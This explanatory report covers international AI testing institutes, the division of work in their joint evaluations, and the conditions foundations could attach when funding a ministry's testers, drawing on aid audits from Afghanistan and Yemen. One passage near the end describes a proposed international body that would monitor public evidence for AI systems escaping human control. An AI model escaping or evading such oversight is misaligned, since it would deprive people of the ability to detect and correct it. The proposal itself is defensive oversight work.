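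No AI ranking yet has that kind of influence. The closest recent equivalent is probably *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-hosted organisation. It assesses how ready 24 countries are to handle the risks of advanced AI and finds most of them weaker in technical evaluation than in institutions. It also warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking or judgement of any country.

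### The network and its three joint tests

Ten governments or their institutes belong to the main international network of AI evaluation bodies: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom began coordinating it.

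Some members of the network openly want influence from it. When the UK government announced the new name, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain would "lead from the front" and "shape the global future of AI". Two months later, NIST said the US centre would use the network's discussions to advocate for American interests as well as for good measurement.

The members have published three joint tests:

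- In November 2024, the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta, on three sets of questions. It did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.
- In February 2025, one part of the second exercise tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. Another part covered cybersecurity.
- In July 2025, the third exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

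No further joint test had appeared by October 2026, and the network has turned to written guidance instead. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members met in Seoul in the summer as they completed their first best-practice document. That document advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, getting the best performance from a model, and making results comparable.

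### Who designed the tests and who ran them

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the reports on all three exercises to record what each institute did. It distinguishes design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computers, data, money and access to models that the test needs.

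The table counts exercises. An institute "shaped" a test if it led the work or contributed something new, such as tasks, measures or its own variation of the test.

| Institute | Led | Ran models | Shaped the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
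| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The leaders of each exercise also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Kenya, the only African member, started with a small role. In the second exercise, its staff labelled the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the section on that language, but Singapore ran the models on its own platform and wrote the labelling guide.

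Kenya did more in the third exercise, for which its institute built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. France was the only other non-leading member to contribute new tasks. Singapore's team then ran Kenya's tasks and scored them by its own methods. Of the four non-leading members that contributed substantially to the design, only Kenya had no record of running a model.

Both reports credit the Kenyan staff as co-authors. Adan and colleagues argue that such credit is different from the power to evaluate. Nothing in the public record indicates that Kenya could have repeated the tests, continued them or changed how they were scored.

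Poverty does not fully explain the division of work, because Canada has no record of running models either. Canada may have preferred to specialise in translation and analysis, and Kenya may have agreed to do the same. The reports don't show whether this is what happened, and they may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

The division of work may have affected quality. In the third exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the scoring model, and generally did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the network, and Kenya did not control the scoring. But leading an exercise evidently does not guarantee good scoring in one's own language, since Japan was one of the leaders of the second exercise and the scorer did worst in Japanese, with 18.9 per cent disagreement.

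Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects, including Kenya's parts in two of the joint tests. Projects that African researchers designed but ran on other people's infrastructure achieved partial independence at most. One group translated science and truthfulness questions into six African languages but tested the models with free credits that OpenAI could withdraw. By contrast, Sunbird AI in Uganda achieved high independence using about 20 hours on powerful chips, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant. The foundation had no say in the design.

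This comparison partly follows from the definitions, because the researchers counted the ability to run tests as part of independence and treated a foundation's grant as money the recipient controls. It still suggests that a modest cash grant can give a testing team control that network membership does not. The risk is that the minister gains the same control.

The reports show that Singapore ran the tests and Kenya wrote some of the questions, but a foreign official who saw only the list of ten members might suppose that they all did similar work. Membership is therefore likely to impress people who know little about testing, while specialists will look at what each member did. Kenya may have earned some respect from specialists because its tasks covered risks common in its region that the exercise might otherwise have missed.

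### The American request for first access

Even the network's coordinator depends on another government. Early access to models had become a mark of national standing, and on 16 June 2026 a British minister cited it in the House of Lords as evidence that the country was not a bystander in AI security. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister said UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release.

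The American government was already seeking access to new models before its partners. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Trump's executive order of June 2026 provided for the government to preview certain models, on a voluntary basis, before any other trusted partner. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

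Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, a reason unrelated to the quality of British testing. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had withheld, but said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

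The timing still embarrassed Britain. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations that week, promoting UK AISI as a leader in AI safety and Britain as an "honest broker" between countries. He wanted a single set of global principles and standards, but Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

In October the Telegraph reported that the Americans had dropped the request. A Reuters account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), described this as a softer American stance on international safety work. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* says that Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles with helping the talks. Nobody has said publicly whether the institute's technical reputation played a part. When asked how long the arrangement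 would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A foundation that pays for engineers in a smaller country should expect even less certainty. Its grant could make the team capable of testing an unreleased American model, but the US government could still ask the developer to wait.

### Testing with Chinese institutions

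China is outside the network, but official contacts have grown. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a channel that would let each government tell the other about AI incidents that threaten national security. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

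Testing a model together is very different from exchanging practices, which can take place at a meeting. Joint testing might require both sides to share unreleased models, working attack methods, or the computers on which they run them.

Supporters of closer cooperation can point out that people worldwide already download Chinese models. A Chinese partner with early access might find a danger before the weights were public, while the developer could still fix it. An alert channel would also work better if both governments measured danger the same way. Otherwise, an incident one side considered urgent might look routine to the other.

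Some researchers already cooperate across this divide. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's project on AI safety, with contributors from companies such as Huawei and Tencent and from European research groups. Their report calls on countries to coordinate safety tests so that others can compare and review the evidence. It represents only the writing group's views, so it shows interest among experts but does not commit Beijing to anything.

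The first objection to joint testing is that the tests can contain dangerous information. A good test of whether a model can attack a power grid may teach the people who run it how to attack one. Canada's institute has written in favour of openness about evaluations, but would still withhold sensitive data on cyberattacks and on biological or chemical weapons. Sharing such material with a rival's experts would be riskier than sharing it with an ally's, and Chinese officials could reasonably have the same worry about American testers.

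Mistrust between the US and China makes joint testing harder. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report accusations of AI theft alongside the talks. The experts they interviewed saw more room for cooperation on shared cybersecurity weaknesses and crisis management. A Chinese institute might also be unable to publish a finding that embarrassed its government. Foreign partners would have to ask whether the US centre is similarly constrained, given reports that officials told it to pause publication.

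The objection about standing seems weaker in China's case. A joint test would not imply legal recognition, and most states recognise Beijing anyway. Its leaders also have more prominent ways to show their importance, such as summits. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes James Chen, a scholar of diplomacy at Tamkang University in Taipei, as saying that Trump had "elevated Xi's international stature to unprecedented heights" after Xi welcomed him at the airport in Shenzhen in November. That is one scholar's opinion, but a technical report on a chatbot would surely add very little to Xi's stature. A government that few others will meet would have much more to gain from the same report.

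The two countries could begin by separately running the same harmless tests, such as tests of how reliably models follow instructions, and comparing results. Neither would need to hand over an unreleased model or a set of attacks. But each would have to believe the other's figures, which would be difficult for the most important tests.

### A club without political conditions

Governments that can't or won't join the existing network now have another option. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The founders include Brazil, Indonesia and two countries under heavy Western sanctions, Iran and Russia. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The agreement emphasises open participation without conditions tied to political systems or values,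 according to Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*.

Members quickly said what joining showed about them. Ethiopia's technology ministry said the country's membership reflected its growing commitment to AI and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Iran's ambassador described his government's approach as constructive.

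The comparison with friendly election observers is limited, because the new organisation's stated aims are cooperation, training and shared standards, and it has not published any tests. But its existence makes exclusion a weaker punishment. If a foundation or a Western institute turned away the hypothetical ministry over its jailed opponents, the minister could still sign an AI agreement in front of the cameras in Shanghai.

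### Whether membership improves a reputation

No published study appears to have measured whether taking part in a joint AI test or joining the network made other governments think better of a member. Adan and colleagues recorded who received credit, but not how much that credit mattered. The claims about leadership come mostly from ministers praising their own institutes. One exception is Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who told the BBC in October 2026 that Britain was the best country to lead global regulation of AI. He is not a neutral judge, because Microsoft helps fund research through UK AISI and has agreed to let the institute test its models.

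The network also seems unlikely to work as election observation did. Governments found observers hard to refuse because foreign governments rewarded countries that seemed democratic and treated refusal as suspicious. India is absent from the AI network, but few people would infer that it has something to hide. Aid and trade do not visibly depend on membership either. Without such rewards, a government has less to gain by joining for show, and outsiders have less reason to draw conclusions from whether it joins.

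Britain, Japan and Singapore had strong technical reputations before the network existed, so comparing members with non-members would not show whether joint testing adds to a government's standing. Researchers could instead show officials in several countries a description of an unfamiliar institute and vary its role at random. In one version the institute would belong to no network, in another it would have translated questions for a joint test, and in a third it would have run the models itself. If officials trusted the second institute nearly as much as the third, governments could gain standing by making small contributions to tests that others run.

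## Which conditions on funding work?

A foundation that decides to pay for the ministry's engineers can still restrict what the money may buy, specify who may read the results and set conditions for ending payments. Public bodies that test AI are too new to show how well such terms work. There is a longer record for American aid to Afghanistan after 2021, because a government watchdog kept checking whether the safeguards worked.

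### What American auditors found in Afghanistan

The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) investigated how much American money reached the Taliban even though Washington was paying charities and UN agencies instead of ministries. For *U.S. Funds Benefitting the Taliban-Controlled Government* (2024), SIGAR questioned 144 organisations that had carried out American-funded work. Of the 65 that replied, 38 had paid the Taliban-run government a total of at least $10.9 million, including $10.4 million in taxes. The rest went on utility bills, fees and customs duties.

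American law allowed these payments, and they came to about 0.4 per cent of the $2.8 billion the United States had provided since the takeover. The real share was probably higher. More than half of the organisations did not answer, and UN agencies, which received about 63 per cent of American funding over two of those years, did not collect figures on what their subcontractors paid.

The audit is more critical of the donors' own safeguards. State Department rules required a clause on reporting foreign taxes in 48 of the agreements that SIGAR examined, but officials left it out of 11. The department could produce tax reports for only nine of the 48, and those nine showed no tax, yet its partners told SIGAR that they had paid $2.18 million in taxes, fees, duties and utilities. Part of the gap exists because the rules covered only value-added tax and customs duties, but the department also hardly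 enforced its reporting condition. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, SIGAR also found that two State Department bureaus could not prove they had followed their own vetting policies for aid groups that received $293 million.

In 2022 the Taliban ordered charities to sign agreements with the relevant ministries before starting work. By the end of 2023, 16 of the State Department's 37 partners had signed, according to SIGAR's *Memorandums of Understanding (MOU) with Taliban-Led Ministries* (2025). The other 21 had finished their projects, were working from abroad or did not need to sign.

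The results were mixed. All ten mine-clearance partners signed the agreements, and four said the agreements improved their work because local officials could see that the government had approved it. State Department officials also persuaded the Taliban to grant a verbal waiver that let 44 women return to their jobs. Groups that worked with refugees and displaced people had more trouble. Approval could take six months. One ministry objected to apprenticeships, including those the project had promised to women, and the State Department agreed to drop them. A Taliban official pressed another group to hire his relatives, and it hired two. The group's country director resigned after an internal investigation.

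American officials drew up 14 principles for these agreements. Partners were not to share lists of aid recipients, give the Taliban a role in recruitment, or display Taliban flags and ministry seals. But the principles were optional, and nobody at the State Department had to read what the partners signed. SIGAR compared four of the agreements with their equivalents under the previous, American-backed government and found few changes. This suggests that who enforced the agreements mattered more than how they were worded.

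SIGAR's *A Broken Aid System* (2025) is much harsher. After interviewing almost 90 people, the watchdog concluded that the Taliban used every means they had, including force, to steer aid to their supporters. Some interviewees accused UN officials of demanding bribes for contracts and sharing the proceeds with the Taliban. One aid organisation guessed that only 30 to 40 per cent of donors' money reached the population. That is a single estimate, and most of the witnesses were anonymous, which makes their claims hard to check. They had good reason to hide their names, as SIGAR heard that an Afghan aid worker had been killed for exposing the diversion of food to Taliban training camps.

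In *Taliban deny claims in US report*, Blackburn reports that a spokesman for the Taliban's economy ministry rejected the findings and said that aid reached Afghans through UN offices without Taliban intervention. That is hard to reconcile with the Taliban's own 2022 procedure, under which a ministry's opinion prevails when it disagrees with a charity over where to work or whom to help. Blackburn also reports that the UN mission acknowledged attempts at interference and said it took allegations of corruption seriously, had them investigated promptly, and wanted anyone with evidence to come forward. Five people told SIGAR that they had already reported meddling or kickbacks to UN contacts, who did nothing.

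### What bypass funding prevented and what it cost

Paying charities and UN agencies kept most of the money out of the ministries' budgets and left aid groups some room to refuse. Of the 65 organisations that answered SIGAR's first questionnaire, 17 reported direct pressure from the Taliban, such as demands to approve projects or choose staff. Most said they had been able to turn such requests down. One group refused to give a ministry its recipient lists.

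Routing aid around the Taliban did not stop them from claiming credit for it. Aid groups told SIGAR that the Taliban used deliveries as propaganda. SIGAR warned that this could help legitimise the government in Afghans' eyes, but did not measure whether it had. The aid also bought little influence. SIGAR (2025) judged that American aid might have staved off famine but had not dissuaded the Taliban from taking American hostages or dismantling women's rights.

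The greatest cost came from passing money through several organisations between the donor and the recipient. SIGAR found that international bodies kept between 6.5 and 14 per cent for overheads. It also cites a University of Washington study of health programmes, in which international charities spent 15 to 30 per cent of their budgets on general overheads and as much again on head-office staff for each project. If $1 million passed through a UN agency that kept 6.5 per cent, an international charity that kept 30 per cent and a local charity that kept 10 per cent, about $589,000 would be left for the work, before any taxes or bribes.

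Each layer also made it harder for donors to see what happened to their money. Fear of helping the Taliban pushed donors towards short-term relief. An American official who ran aid under a different hostile regime complained to SIGAR about delivering flour every day when the money could "help the community build a bakery". Several experts told SIGAR that donors should offer ministries limited technical assistance, such as training and advice. One aid worker described Syria's water ministry under Bashar al-Assad as "a building of people interested in pipes and flanges". Supporters of the invented grant see the eight engineers in roughly the same way.

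A testing grant would need one intermediary at most, so the foundation would lose far less of the money before it arrived. But permission would still be a problem. Aid workers in Afghanistan depended on the authorities for registration, visas and bank transfers, no matter who paid their wages. A university team that tests AI would need the same government's permission to exist.

### A mandate in law

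A donor can favor testing bodies that are backed by statute, or withhold part of its funding until a parliament passes such a law. A statute should make it harder for a minister to close a testing body or change its purpose suddenly. How much protection it gives depends on its terms, as two American proposals illustrate.

By June 2026, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, had gone further than the other proposal and was before a House committee. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish the US centre inside NIST and authorise $20 million a year. The centre's director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That would address the complaint that decision-makers ignored the centre's work in June.

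The bill would protect publication much less. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, with no explicit limit on dismissal. The centre could not release a company's information without that company's consent. It would have no power to make or enforce rules, and the section creating it would expire after five years. The bill would also bar the centre from working with similar institutes in "foreign adversary" countries, a legal category that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This would rule out joint tests with Chinese institutes for as long as the law lasted.

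The other, more generous proposal would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let the centre charge fees to large developers and to the private auditors it licensed, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. A compulsory fee is much safer than a gift from the same company, because the company cannot threaten to withdraw it. But this was only a discussion draft, and passing either measure would only authorise the money, which Congress would still have to appropriate separately.

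### Publication, ring-fences and open tools

The right to publish matters more to the public than almost any other term, and it is among the easiest to evade. A clause that lets the team publish "where appropriate" doesn't protect that right, because the ministry decides what is appropriate. A stronger clause would make publication automatic after, say, 90 days, unless the ministry gave a written reason for delay. Some delays would be justified, for example to keep a working method for attacking a power grid secret.

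The team could still publish a list of the models it had tested. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for the decisions of AI companies. A company could withhold the content of a record for a stated reason and period, but could never hide that the record existed. If the engineers followed this rule, outsiders could notice that the ministry had tested a model in March and released nothing by December. They would not learn what the test found, and a determined minister could keep the test off the list.

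A ring-fence limits the grant to named tasks, such as biosecurity tests. The foundation can enforce one by paying in instalments, asking for separate accounts and sending its own auditor. It fails when the ministry would have paid for the same tests anyway. Small concessions can also weaken it over time. The American officials who removed apprenticeships from an Afghan project probably thought they were saving the rest of it, and they may have been right. A donor will find each small concession easy to justify unless it has decided beforehand which tasks it will never give up. The foundation could write the grant so that the ministry may add models to the testing list but not remove any.

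Requiring open-source outputs protects against a different danger, that the government closes the team or keeps its work for itself. If the engineers publish their software and question sets online every month, testers elsewhere can keep using them whatever happens to the ministry. The condition suits question sets, scoring tools and translations, but not software that breaks into computers. It also doesn't cover findings, so the team could comply by publishing all its code and none of its results.

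### The donor's name and the donor's share

American officials wanted Taliban flags kept away from aid. A foundation would worry more about its own name, which the minister could use to suggest that a respected critic approved of the government. The foundation could forbid the ministry to put the foundation's logo on reports, mention the foundation at launches or invite foundation staff to be photographed.

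A ban on branding that goes too far would hide the donor from the public. Citizens are entitled to know who pays their officials, and a newspaper report exposing a hidden foreign donor would harm the testers more than a logo would. The foundation can avoid this by publishing the grant's size and terms on its own website while staying out of the ministry's publicity. Disclosure might also reduce the credit the minister receives, as it did for the local government in the Bangladeshi sanitation experiment.

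A cap on any one donor's share of the budget limits how much a testing body depends on that donor. Suppose a body has a budget of $10 million, which is what the US centre receives each year, and a donor gives it another $5 million. The donor would then supply a third of the $15 million total, and if it left, a third of the work would have to stop. The same gift to UK AISI, which has a budget of £66 million, would be about 5 per cent of the total.

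The largest gift that a cap allows is the rest of the body's budget multiplied by the cap and divided by one minus the cap. If the body has $10 million from other sources, a cap of 20 per cent allows a gift of $2.5 million ($10 million × 0.2 ÷ 0.8), and a cap of 10 per cent allows about $1.1 million.

Caps are easy to get round:

- The government can reduce its own contribution after the gift arrives. If it cuts the $10 million to $7 million, a $5 million donor supplies 42 per cent.
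- A donor can stay under the cap for the whole body while paying for nearly all of one team. The cap should apply to each team as well.
- Computing credits and seconded staff may not count as money. The body should add them at their market price.
- Several donors may depend on the same fortune or the same company, in which case the cap should treat them as one.

Caps on funding can't limit the influence a developer gains by granting access to unreleased models, because that access doesn't appear in a testing body's budget. A developer that gives the body no money can still have more influence over it than any foundation.

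### Pooled money that lasts for years

Engineers whose funding lasts only one year have to think about the donor every year. Adan and colleagues found that all 12 African evaluation projects they studied relied on temporary resources, such as research grants and free credits. None had all three of a permanent team, its own computing power and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's institute came closest, with a team and a mandate but no publicly documented computing power of its own. The researchers conclude that project grants can pay for good individual tests but are poorly suited to tracking models over time as developers update them.

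Several donors could instead pay into a common fund for five years, and an independent board could distribute the money. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend this arrangement for supervisors inside AI companies. All the companies would contribute, and a separate body would pay the supervisors, so that nobody drew a salary from the company they were checking. They model this on bank supervision and take a test of independence from NASA, where a team with its own managers and budget checks software that could endanger astronauts. They also suggest asking who can dismiss the supervisors and who pays their pensions. The ministry does both for its engineers, so a pooled fund would protect them from the donors but not from the minister.

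Pooling funds also has drawbacks. An Australian review of the World Bank's trust fund for Afghanistan, cited by SIGAR, found that slow purchasing rules delayed projects. A large donor can dominate a pool as easily as it can dominate a single institution. SIGAR also observed that governments liked giving through UN agencies partly because being one donor among many shielded them from criticism. A foundation that joins a pool to protect the engineers' independence may also stop paying attention to what they do.

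### Deciding in advance when to leave

The best evidence for exit triggers comes from Yemen. In the late 2010s the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country's north, were diverting aid and had announced a 2 per cent tax on it. Closer monitoring and diplomacy failed to stop them. The United States then persuaded other donors to agree on six "red lines", which included dropping the tax and registering aid recipients by fingerprint or similar means. When the Houthis did not comply, the United States suspended most of its aid to their territory in March 2020, with exceptions for some food aid and treatment of cholera and acute malnutrition.

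Other donors did not join the suspension. A year later the United States lifted it, and aid workers reported an "improved environment", with easier travel and progress on removing unacceptable terms from their agreements. SIGAR calls this an example of a suspension that worked. The evidence is fairly thin, consisting mainly of internal government memos and aid workers' impressions, and donors have had to suspend aid to Houthi areas at least twice since. But the Houthis knew what the donors wanted and could get the aid restored by doing it.

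In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled almost all American aid to Afghanistan, saying that the Taliban were diverting it. RFE/RL reports that the State Department's refugee bureau told SIGAR nobody had explained why individual awards were ending or asked for its views. According to SIGAR (2025), the cuts ended programmes for emergency food, mothers' and children's health, tuberculosis and girls' education. Nobody told the Taliban what changes would restore the money, so the cuts gave them little reason to behave better.

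Fixing the triggers before the first payment also guards against the foundation's own bias, because after two years its staff will know the engineers and want the project to succeed. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such rules to the limits at which stock exchanges halt trading, which are set in advance, while people are calm. They also admit that the rules leave some discretion, because somebody still has to decide whether a trigger has been met.

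That decision is especially hard where officials cannot safely complain. A trigger such as "the minister suppresses a finding" is useless if nobody outside the ministry would ever learn of it. The foundation should choose events that it can see, and treat silence as one of them. For the invented grant, the triggers might be:

- The team misses its date for publishing the list of models it has tested.
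- The ministry refuses an unannounced visit from the foundation's auditor.
- More than two of the eight engineers move to the police, the army or the intelligence service.
- A panel that both sides named at the start finds that officials used the team's tools against the government's critics.

The foundation could respond to the first breach with a written question and to the next by withholding an instalment, and end the grant only if the ministry still did nothing. Setting aside three months' pay would keep the engineers from suffering for the minister's decision. A larger grant makes the threat of withholding money stronger, but it also makes the foundation more reluctant to carry it out. If the ministry could easily find $2.4 million elsewhere, it might not care about losing the grant.

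### Agency foundations

One existing American structure for keeping donors at a distance is the agency foundation, a charity that Congress sets up to collect private money and spend it in support of a public agency. The foundation for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has raised $2.2 billion since 1995. In 2024 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counted seven such charities for research agencies and argued that NIST should have one too. It reported that they raised an average of $67 for every dollar of federal support. That figure doesn't measure whether the agencies stayed independent of their donors.

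The proposed charity would do things that NIST does badly or slowly. It could pay visiting scientists close to what industry offers, since federal law allows charities to lend staff to agencies. It could also run prize competitions for better tests and quickly fund an evaluation when a new model appeared. The Great American AI Act would limit what visiting staff could do. Outside fellows who worked on AI for an agency would have to certify that they would not perform "inherently governmental functions", tasks that only officials may carry out. A fellow could presumably test a model but not decide whether the government should buy it.

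*A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*, a similar proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes problems at other agencies' foundations. The National Football League funded brain disease research through the foundation for the National Institutes of Health, and critics accused it of trying to influence who would carry out the research. Coca-Cola gave the CDC's foundation money for work on obesity and diet. FAS would therefore ban anonymous gifts, make donors declare their interests, and give them no say over projects.

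These rules would suit an evaluation body better than direct gifts would, but they have two drawbacks. FAS says donations should not lead to a focus on specific projects. That would stop a company from steering money away from tests of its own products, but it would also stop a philanthropic foundation from paying only for biosecurity tests. FAS also expects companies to be among the donors and does not exclude those whose models NIST examines. Letting those companies donate to a body that judges AI products seems a mistake. A law could instead require AI developers to pay fees and forbid them to donate.

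By June 2024 the House Science Committee had approved the EPIC Act, a bill to create the NIST foundation, but the charity could not be set up until the bill became law. Neither of the proposals to put the US centre into law mentions such a charity. Anyone planning a gift would have to ask NIST whether Congress has since authorised the foundation and, if so, who may contribute.

The model also depends on a legislature that ministers do not control. In the country with jailed opposition leaders, an agency foundation would probably have the minister's allies on its board.

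### Paying somebody else

The foundation could avoid the ministry by funding a university or charity to run the tests. It would keep control of the money, and the researchers could publish without a minister's approval. But they would find it harder to obtain unreleased models. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues write in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) that no other independent body has matched UK AISI's access. An outside team in a repressive country might also need a permit, and the officials who issue it could ask for favours, as they did in Afghanistan.

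The team could work from abroad, which would solve the permit problem but lose some of the local knowledge that made the grant worthwhile. More of that knowledge might be preserved if researchers in the country wrote test questions in its languages while a university elsewhere ran the models and published the results. This is close to the division of labour that left Kenya with little control over its own tests, so the contract should let the local researchers run the tests and take the tools with them.

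Bollinger and colleagues instead propose an international body to watch for signs that AI systems were escaping human control. It would use public evidence, such as conversations that users share online and records of internet infrastructure. Universities, charities, governments and individuals could all contribute, and no single government would run it. The researchers think steady funding from outside the AI industry is the most valuable step anyone could take, and that philanthropists could pay for the body now.

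They acknowledge its weaknesses. It could not compel companies to hand over their records, which contain the most useful evidence. Hackers would want what it collected, and governments might lose interest in it. The proposal draws on 14 expert interviews and has not been tried. It covers models already in use, so it would complement testing before release but could not replace it. If even some of the allegations against UN officials in Afghanistan are true, international status would not guarantee good behaviour.

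### Three governments

The protection that funding conditions give depends on the government. In each of the three invented cases below, a technology ministry has asked a foreign foundation for $2.4 million to employ eight testers for three years.

| Condition | Democracy in a rights dispute | Electoral autocracy | Unrecognised regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Useful, since courts can enforce it | Weak, since the ruling party can rewrite it | No practical value |
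| Right to publish | Write it into the grant | Pay only after publication | Publish from abroad |
| Ring-fence | Biosecurity and cyber tests | Biosecurity tests only | No money for the ministry |
| Open tools | Yes, except attack software | Yes, except attack software | Yes, as the main form of help |
| Donor's name | Disclose normally | Disclose, but attend no events | Disclose all contact |
| Cap | 20 per cent of the body's budget | 20 per cent, and no team wholly dependent | Does not apply |
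| Pooled, multi-year money | Five years | Quarterly instalments | Through a body outside the country |
| Exit triggers | A court ruling or a breach of terms | Events visible from outside, including silence | End contact if officials misuse it |

Human rights groups criticise the democracy for detaining asylum seekers in harsh conditions. Its judges have ruled against the government twice, and its newspapers report on the camps every week. Most of the funding conditions can work here. If the minister suppressed a finding, an engineer could tell a journalist, a member of parliament could ask about it, and the foundation could sue for breach of contract. The main risk is that the home affairs ministry borrows the team to choose software for screening migrants, so the ring-fence should exclude border control by name. The foundation could reasonably pay the ministry directly, provided the body's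 other funding was at least $3.2 million a year, which would keep the foundation's $800,000 within the 20 per cent cap.

The electoral autocracy has jailed its main opposition leaders, like the government in the original case. Its courts would not enforce the grant's terms against a minister, and its engineers could not safely complain. The foundation's only leverage is therefore withholding the next instalment. It could pay for biosecurity tests each quarter, after the team had posted its list of models, its code and its results on a website outside the country. Cyber tests would be too easy to turn against dissidents. If the ministry rejected quarterly publication, the foundation would find out before spending anything and could fund a university abroad instead.

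The ministry might accept these terms and follow them for years, because biosecurity results rarely embarrass anyone. The conditions would then have worked, but the foundation would know very little about how the minister would treat an embarrassing result.

The unrecognised regime took power by force, and several countries have imposed sanctions on its leaders, so the foundation's lawyers would first have to check whether a grant is legal. The American licence for Afghanistan, for example, authorises many dealings with governing institutions but forbids transfers to the Taliban themselves, apart from payments such as taxes, fees and utility bills. Other donors might object even to a legal grant. A donor official told SIGAR that the United States withdrew its funding from the UN refugee agency after the agency pursued an agreement to give the Taliban's foreign ministry money and technical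 support. The same official said that donors and the UN usually need two or three years to agree on how to deal with a newly hostile regime.

The conditions would be little more than requests, because no court, parliament or free press would back them. Paying eight salaries would be hard to justify, but the foundation could still publish testing tools in the country's main languages and pay exiled researchers to use them. It could also ask an international body to maintain a contact point where the regime's officials could report a dangerous model. The regime might publicise the contact as a sign of acceptance, but a warning about a pathogen would probably justify that risk, and the foundation would not have funded the team that sent it.
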